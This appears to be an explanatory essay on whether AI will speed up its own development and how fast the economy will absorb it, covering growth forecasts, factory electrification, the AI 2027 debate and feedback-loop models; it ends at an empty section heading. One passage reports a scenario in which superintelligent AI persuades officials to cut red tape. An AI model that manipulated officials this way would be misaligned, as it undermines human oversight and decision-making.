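# Skeptical and accelerationist views on AI diffusion and recursive self-improvement, and how to test them

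## What the two sides claim, and the terms they use

Economists, AI researchers and AI companies disagree widely about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the economy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has suggested that AI could bring economic growth of 10–15% a year. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford academic compares that figure with a current American rate of about 2% and calls the expectation an illusion. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, in about seven at 10% and in five at 15%. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that transforms the economy over decades.

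Amodei's growth forecast varies. Early in 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that growth might reach 10–20%. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists higher forecasts, including 30% a year or more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy and a later paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu both define "explosive growth" as 30% a year for the whole world. Amodei's range is below that threshold.

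People often argue about two questions as if they were one. The first is whether AI capabilities will accelerate because AI speeds up the making of better AI. The second is how fast the economy will absorb whatever AI can do. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, combines both into the question of whether AI is "normal". But Narayanan and Kapoor use that word for three things at once: a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation on how to treat it. A reader can accept one of these and reject another.

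Anthropic's economists have published scenarios that show why the two questions need separate answers. In their middle case, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, yet people still do most knowledge tasks without it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme case would probably require both AI that improves itself and quick adoption. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports that in the middle case, American output in 2030 would be 8.3% higher than without AI. In the extreme case, it would be 32.4% higher, with growth reaching 15% a year. Anthropic does not present the extreme case as a prediction. In its model, growth of the size Amodei talks about requires both self-improvement and quick adoption.

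"Accelerationist" here means someone who expects AI progress or its economic effects to speed up sharply within years. The term describes a prediction, and people who make it don't necessarily support the political movement that wants AI to go faster. For example, in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark forecast much more capable AI but also write that the world should have the option to slow or pause its development. A skeptic doubts runaway AI progress, fast economic absorption of AI, or both.

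### Who holds which view

Amodei expects AI both to advance and to spread through the economy quickly, but he is surer about the advance. He gives a 90% chance that a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI at the level of Nobel laureates running in very many copies, will exist within ten years, and roughly even odds that it will come within one to three. He thinks trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at a stretch five. He gave this uncertainty as his reason for not buying more computing capacity, since a company that builds for demand a year too early can go bankrupt.

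Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues hold a stronger accelerationist view. Their *AI 2027* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and far exceed human ability by about the end of that year.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas argue that growth would not reach double digits even if AI capabilities exploded. Patel, in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, introduces Imas as Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind and a professor at the University of Chicago. Imas has also argued, with Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics, that an intelligence explosion is less likely than many believe because ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, though his doubts about growth do not depend on that argument. Garicano told Yascha Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI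 is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one, but that slow steps such as clinical trials will hold growth below what Silicon Valley predicts. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the work of the growth economist Charles Jones, that AI will advance rapidly but have modest effects on total growth for a decade or two.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, argues that AI can so far automate only short pieces of AI research, that returns to such research diminish, and that no acceleration is yet visible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both runaway growth in AI capabilities and a fast economic transformation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is hard to classify. He has long doubted that one AI system could race ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself, but he has also argued that machines able to replace human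 workers could eventually make the economy double in a matter of months or less.

Some people think the question about feedback gets more attention than it deserves. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, thinks that steady progress at the present rate would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, even without an intelligence explosion. Favaro and Clark partly agree. They would expect major changes even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because most of the economy has yet to use existing AI, though they think such a freeze is unlikely.

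### From invention to diffusion

How long absorption takes depends on the steps between a laboratory result and a more productive economy. Narayanan's slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a method or a capability, such as a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Innovation turns the capability into a product, and Narayanan's example is a code editor with built-in AI. Diffusion starts with early adopters, such as people who make simple apps with AI, and continues with adaptation, when people change what they do because the product exists.

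Adoption and diffusion are different. A company adopts AI when it decides to start using it, which may take an afternoon. AI has diffused through the company once its procedures, staffing and rules have changed enough for it to benefit from the tool. Amodei described to Patel the steps between the two at a large firm: lawyers review the purchase, security and compliance staff approve it, executives explain it to managers two levels below them, someone plans a roll-out to 3,000 developers, and old software has to be rewritten to work with the new tool. A skeptic could agree with that list, but the two sides disagree about how long the steps take. Amodei believes AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast", while Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to the historical pace.

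The numbers that both sides quote measure different steps on this path. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to compare models. In SWE-bench, for example, a model receives the code of a real open-source program and a real bug report, and it passes if its fix satisfies the program's own tests. When models score close to the maximum, researchers call the benchmark saturated, because the scores no longer show which models are better. A high score is evidence about invention, but, as Narayanan's slides note, evaluating a model does not show whether products are useful.

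Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers increase it by using more chips, better chips or longer training, all of which cost money. A model may be better because its developer spent more on compute, so improvement alone doesn't show that AI is helping to build AI.

A company's run rate gives some evidence of adoption. It is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company with sales of $1 billion in its latest month has a run rate of $12 billion. For a fast-growing company, this is far above what it has earned over the past year. If monthly sales rise tenfold over a year at a steady pace, the run rate at the end is more than twice the year's revenue. Run rate also measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain.

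Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion whenever a model cannot do the job. An AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and its copies can share what each of them knows. He argues that it should therefore be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, yet employers hire people all the time and pay them some $50 trillion a year. If Patel is right, slow uptake is evidence of weak capabilities. Amodei replied that individual developers and young start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before large enterprises do. Both groups get the same product, so some of the delay must come from the large firms, unless they have harder work to give it. This comparison does not show how much of the total shortfall the firms account for, and Amodei himself said that the "country of geniuses" does not exist yet. A low adoption figure alone is therefore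 not enough to determine whether organisations are slow or models are inadequate.

Slow adoption of AI across the economy could in turn slow AI progress because, as Amodei pointed out, a developer without revenue cannot raise money or buy the next year's compute.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The idea that AI could speed up its own development goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people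 needed to make, provided they could keep it under control.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything, so it offers little guidance on the earlier period, when AI does some of the research and people do the rest. It also leaves out how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. If a new machine is twice as good at research but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress continues at the same speed and there is no intelligence explosion. Smith reduces the present debate to whether AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find.

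People now call the process recursive self-improvement (RSI), but they mean quite different things by it. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared how people use the term. All the definitions involve feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the term for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Favaro and Clark reserve it for full autonomy, which in their essay means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

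A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles at regular intervals, say every four months, and super-exponentially if the intervals shrink. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. In reality some shortage or physical limit would prevent this, but the example shows how much stricter this definition is than "any feedback".

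Two people can therefore agree on every fact and disagree on whether RSI has begun. Amodei guessed in early 2026 that AI coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he is right, the speedup counts as RSI in Karpathy's usage, because AI is helping to build AI. Lambert would need to know whether the help is making progress accelerate, which a 15–20% gain does not settle. Favaro and Clark would say it is not RSI, because people still run the process.

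AI companies' announcements show the same confusion. In May 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this process recursive self-improvement. A month later Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, said of RSI, "We are not there yet." OpenAI, according to the article *RSI Is the New AGI*, sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems. These statements need not contradict each other, since they may rely on different definitions. Clark's widely repeated forecast has the same problem. Axios gives it as a chance of at least 60% that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028, which is a demanding standard. If the forecast is shortened to "a 60% chance of RSI by 2028", it will seem too cautious to a reader who has the loose definition in mind, because RSI in that sense has already happened.

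In October 2026, Clark told finance officials in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He cited AI's recent results in mathematics and the sciences and the feedback he expects from them. Used this way, "singularity" requires much less than a model that builds the next one alone.

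The METR researchers decided not to use RSI as a technical term. Instead, they ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without faster growth in outside inputs such as spending on compute. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case, in which many years of progress happen in a short time. Framed this way, the dispute is about a quantity that people can try to estimate. The researchers consider their first estimates very loose and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

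## The argument from earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will take decades to diffuse, based on the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which almost every industry can use. They argue that each stage between invention and diffusion has its own speed limit, and that progress at one stage does not remove the delays at the others. If researchers found a much better way to train models tomorrow, a hospital would still need a product that used it, evidence that the product was safe, and staff who knew how to work with it.

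### A speed limit at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor are most tentative about invention. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but they doubt that ideas improve as quickly. AI researchers tend to crowd into popular topics, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the method behind today's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. They say only that this may describe AI research today.

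Some products have become much easier to build. With a large language model, a programmer can make a translation app with little effort. Development is still slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. But that loop has taken more than two decades, because developers could not safely make each round much bigger than the last.

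Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits and learn where a new tool fails. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Organisations change more slowly still. Much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI developer cannot simply collect it and train on it, and privacy rules may stop companies from sharing what they learn. Each industry, and sometimes each company, may have to work out its own way of using AI.

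The delays are longest in high-stakes uses. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications in which institutions make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these applications relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to check. For example, the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it could use a clue that hospitals would not have when they needed the prediction.

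The stages also depend on each other. Developers learn from real use what they need to fix, so each round of improvement has to wait until the previous one has reached users. AI that goes beyond existing human knowledge would face a similar wait, since testing a drug or an economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies limit how many they allow.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if AI improved itself. They accept that RSI might speed up AI methods without bound, though they consider a gradual increase in automation more likely. In their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if RSI is achieved.

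### How factories switched to electricity

Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The machines had to stand along the shafts, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Many owners who switched to electricity put a large motor where the engine had been and changed nothing else, so they saved little. The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. They could then place the machines in the order the work required, and change jobs, hiring and training to suit.

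The economic historian Paul David made this explanation well known. Narayanan and Kapoor cite him for the figure that electricity's benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, which puts them in the early 1920s. Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, found that electricity contributed substantially to total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) only from 1920.

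The length of the delay depends on when one starts counting. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, reports that electricity's share of power in American manufacturing grew from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930, so most factories had no electric power for the first 18 years after Edison's station opened. The national gains took about 20 years to appear, counting from 1900.

In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested whether the need to reorganise held factories back. They used census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. Sending electricity over long distances was still expensive or impossible, so factories within about 70 km of a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage. Cheap electricity mattered more to industries that needed a lot of power, such as flour milling. They therefore measured the gap in productivity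 growth between power-intensive industries and other industries near hydroelectric plants, then subtracted the same gap for places farther away. This comparison cancels out anything that helped a whole county or industry, which should leave the effect of cheap electricity.

By 1900, power-hungry industries near a hydroelectric plant had gained 4% in output per worker, compared with industries that needed less power. The gain reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before the factories had electricity. The factories also reorganised sooner than David's account suggests. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker, relatively fewer craftsmen, more low-skilled production workers and a wider range of occupations.

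When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without regard to location, the gains appeared only in 1930. The long national delay is therefore compatible with the early local gains. The economists conclude that a lack of cheap power held most factories back, and that reorganising was a smaller obstacle than historians had thought.

Printing switched to electricity quickly. The US Government Printing Office changed to electric power in 1895, and by 1900 electricity supplied most of the printing industry's power. Much of the industry also moved quickly to unit drive. A textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, switched to electric motors in 1894 because the river bank was too steep for it to use the water's force directly, even though the motors reportedly had to be at least six times as powerful as anything General Electric had built before.

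The study is a working paper without peer review, and it has data on each industry's electricity use in each city only for 1920. Estimates of the effect in other years rely on distance to a hydroelectric plant. An alternative estimate, based on which counties had a plant in 1900, is much noisier and shows gains only by 1920. However, evidence from individual factories is consistent with the main result. Damron found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those who did not, though the owners who chose to electrify may have run better factories anyway.

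If most factories were slow to electrify because they lacked cheap power, electrification is a weaker precedent for slow diffusion of AI, because anyone with an internet connection can use a new model soon after its release, often at low cost. Skeptics could answer that AI still lacks reliability. A bank that cannot trust a model with its accounts is in much the same position as a factory 200 km from the nearest hydroelectric plant, and reorganising the bank would not help.

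### Fast gains in small areas

Noah Smith generalizes from this research, arguing that once a technology is useful enough to be worth buying, productivity in that part of the economy grows very rapidly for a short time. He therefore doubts that a smooth rise in AI capabilities would produce an equally smooth rise in economic output. As evidence, he cites the 2024 revision of the paper by Fiszbein and colleagues and a 2005 study by Ann Bartel and colleagues of machines with built-in information technology.

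The electrification paper supports him on when the gains began, but less on how fast they came. The gain took from 1890 to 1920 to reach its full 11%, an average of about a third of a percentage point a year. Individual factories may have gained much faster, since factories in the same county could have switched in different years. But the census figures are ten years apart, so we can't tell from them whether a typical factory took one year or nine to make its gains.

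Bartel and colleagues studied a single industry, industrial valve manufacturing. New computer-controlled machines cut the time plants needed to set up, run and inspect a job. The plants that bought them also moved towards custom-made products and required more skill from their operators. These results fit Smith's view that gains can come quickly where a technology is useful, but also Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have to change how they work.

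Neither study shows how many industries reach Smith's threshold at the same time. If they reach it one after another over 30 years, quick gains in each industry add up to slow national growth. If a single AI model became good enough for law, accounting and programming in the same year, the national effect could be sudden. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a sudden effect implausible, because each industry would still need its own products and changes in working practice.

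### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the comparison with earlier technologies. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, but that the boldest users will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT what is missing from a treatment plan without any of this. The paper cites one survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It attributes this speed to AI being general and humanlike enough that a lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal.

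The group also argues that its scenario, *AI 2027*, does not need most of the economy to adopt AI. The adopters that matter most are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies know how to use their own models, face little regulation and can start using a new model at once. If this leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, the group expects it to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group admits that factories and robots would be harder.

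Its third objection concerns learning from real use. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. The group concludes that self-driving cars needed decades because present AI learns inefficiently from data, and that future AI may learn more efficiently. The comparison leaves out the roughly 16 years teenagers have already spent learning to see, move and predict what other people will do. Still, it shows that a learner with the right background needs far less driving practice than today's systems have had.

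In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people in a day, but we can't infer from that how many of them use it, for how long or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor add that use rose dramatically in 2025 once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So low use was partly a design problem, which OpenAI solved with one product update.

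Their figures for doctors are also much lower. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too wide to come from a real change in behaviour. The surveys asked different questions and probably reached different groups of doctors.

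Even if the higher figure were right, the economic effect could still be small. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot may make fewer mistakes, but she still sees each patient and remains responsible for the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made efficient, so those parts were not holding the job back. The remaining obstacles are often regulation or coordination. Air traffic control, for instance, still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although the harm from delaying an upgrade is obvious.

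### What the two teams agree on

The two teams later set out where they agree in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will broadly remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expect people to move to other tasks when AI takes over one, and industries to hand over work gradually as they come to trust the systems. Even in AI research, automating one part of the process would leave another as the bottleneck, so progress would speed up but not dramatically.

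They also agree that if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed or stopped being useful in that case. Both teams expected AI to match or exceed expert scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores are not evidence for one team over the other. Both also thought AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

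The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could come about. In the joint statement, published in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor say that developers cannot build it in a laboratory and will need feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors think that AI companies can build it by automating AI research. Three of them gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as the years by which they thought strong AGI had an even chance of being built.

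### How much the past can tell us

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. The reference class for AI is very small. Narayanan and Kapoor name electricity, computers and the internet, and adding steam power makes four. The cases are also not independent, since the internet spread through computers. People tend to call something a general-purpose technology only after it has spread widely, so the class leaves out any technology that looked promising and failed.

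Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all *n* past cases turned out the same way and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For four slow technologies, that is five in six, which leaves a one-in-six chance that AI would spread faster even if it were an ordinary member of the class. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that history makes slow diffusion the default expectation, though not close to certain.

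With every earlier technology, people had to do the adapting, such as redesigning factories for electric motors and training clerks to use early computers. *Lab vs. Life*, a blog analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas companies had to restructure jobs to suit earlier technologies. If an AI system can learn a company's procedures, rewrite its old software and teach its staff, the delays from that work will shrink as AI improves. We can't estimate by how much from the historical record, because no earlier technology could do this.

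Other delays would remain, including construction and the clinical trials that Garicano points to. A regulator may also refuse to approve a product however good the application is. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help here too, and cites the many officials who already use it, but their use of AI does not show that they approve anything faster.

*Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that bold companies, or countries with few rules, will out-compete cautious ones and force them to follow. Something like this may have happened after the Columbia mill succeeded. A second textile mill with hydroelectric power opened nearby a year later, and trade journals publicised such examples. Fiszbein and colleagues think this may have started the electrification of the whole textile industry, but the process still took decades.

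## Models of AI speeding up AI research

*AI 2027* predicts that AI companies will build strong AGI by automating their own research. Whether they can depends on whether better AI adds to research effort faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists have long used models of research that compare these two effects, and several teams have now applied them to AI.

### The simplest model

Let A stand for the capability of AI and R for the research effort that goes into improving it. In the simplest model, the growth rate of A is proportional to

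R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number raises the rate by only about 50%, which could happen if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless effort rises.

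When AI helps with the research, research effort R depends on AI capability A. Suppose R is proportional to A^φ, where φ (phi) measures how much research effort better AI adds. Doubling capability then doubles effort if φ = 1, but raises it by only about 23% if φ = 0.3. Replacing R with A^φ makes the growth rate proportional to A^(φλ − β), so growth speeds up as AI improves only if φλ is greater than β.

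With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth speeds up only if φ is above 0.83. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.07 at φ = 1 and by about 0.80 at φ = 0.3. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years at φ = 1 and 33 years at φ = 0.3. After ten doublings at φ = 1, AI is about a thousand times as capable and the growth rate has only doubled. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that growth can speed up gradually even when φ is above the threshold.

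The idea behind β comes from the study of other technologies. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of chip density every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity across many industries, products and firms. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* disputes their conclusion. Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from a field's growth and its number of researchers, so anything else that made researchers less effective would also look like a shortage of easy ideas.

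### If AI did all the research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. They assume that the amount of hardware stays fixed, so all further progress must come from software, which includes training methods, data and ways of using a trained model. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call that a software intelligence explosion.

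They explain the mechanism with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps growing at that rate, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency then becomes infinite eight months after the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

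Eth and Davidson measure this with the "returns to software R&D", the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the simple model, the returns are roughly λ/β. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, so φ is 1 and the threshold is a return of 1.

The research group Epoch AI used past data to make a rough estimate of returns in image recognition, which came to 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Computer chips would also pass the test. Davidson had earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, though Forethought warns that this may be somewhat too high.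 Moore's Law is a standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet the extra researchers produced a much larger proportional increase in computing power. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore does not by itself rule out an explosion.

The image-recognition estimate covers only the efficiency of training. Eth and Davidson think improvements in how people use trained models could as much as double the returns, and new capabilities could plausibly double them again, so their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when computing power was growing fast, and software might improve less if hardware stayed fixed. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range includes values above and below the threshold.

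Progress could be fast even below the threshold. Eth and Davidson estimate that software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and they guess that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took a month and the returns were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress would slow, but software would still improve about 30-fold within a year. With returns of 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

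### Feedback as a graph

AI companies have not reached full automation, so we cannot use Eth and Davidson's threshold to judge how strong the feedback is now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that also covers research by people and AI together. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, also wrote the METR note on definitions of RSI.

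They draw AI development as a graph in which arrows run from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by 1%. The central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less training compute to reach the same capability. For example, the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

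Algorithmic efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. It does so directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It also makes models more capable, and more capable models help find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop.

The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and 1% more capability gives 0.3% more new discoveries. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. If either elasticity were zero, the loop would have no effect, however large the other was. The strengths of the two loops add up to a total elasticity. With outside inputs held constant, growth in efficiency speeds up if the total is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

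This is the same threshold as in the simple model, with algorithmic efficiency as A. The single-arrow loop has strength 1 − β, and the core loop has strength φλ. These strengths add up to more than 1 exactly when φλ is greater than β.

Including money in the graph adds more feedback loops. Better AI earns revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. If these economic loops were strong enough, they could sustain an acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening within AI companies already, but they left economic loops out of their numerical estimate for simplicity and because they expect loops through the wider economy to be slower.

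### Acceleration in only some capabilities

The core loop needs only the capabilities that help improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow, as opposed to the broad capabilities that raise economic output. AI might become extremely good at speeding up training code without getting much better at running a warehouse. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while broad capabilities and the economy did not. In practice, the two kinds of capability would not be so separate. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to cover many tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming, and some of the gains could spread to other work.

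AI may also speed up only part of AI research. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute one of them needs by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency has not quite doubled, and further improvements to the same process save almost nothing. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already gets 50% of what is physically possible out of a chip, it can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues think such limits are likely to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

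### An estimate for today's feedback

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the core loop by multiplying three factors. If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

The first factor is the return to research, λ/β. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. An earlier study estimated that efficiency triples each year. Staff at leading AI companies and the world's stock of AI chips have also each roughly tripled yearly, so the return is about 1.

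The second factor is how much capability rises with efficiency. The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Across past models, the score rose by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. The economists assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount, which gives an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale they use.

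The third factor is how much research effort one more ECI point adds. No study has measured this directly. If the other two factors are 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 1/6.5 to reach the threshold, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

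Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison with developers' reports. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, researchers had no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and even a correct figure would overstate the gain in research, which also needs compute. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be strengthening.

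The 9% is an average, and the latest gains may be larger. For example, if productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last five points would have added about 15%, close to the threshold.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms are improving, which nobody knows precisely. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. If we put each into their formula and leave the rest unchanged, the threshold moves a great deal:

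| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5× (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (the value they use) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold is 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew fivefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would be about 23%.

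Another way to estimate the third factor gives skeptics some support. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. They put this relative value at about 0.15–0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running models to reach the threshold. At 0.15, even the whole budget would not quite be enough. But the range comes from work published in 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks and models. Companies also do not publish what they spend on running models for research.

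### Scarce compute and slow training

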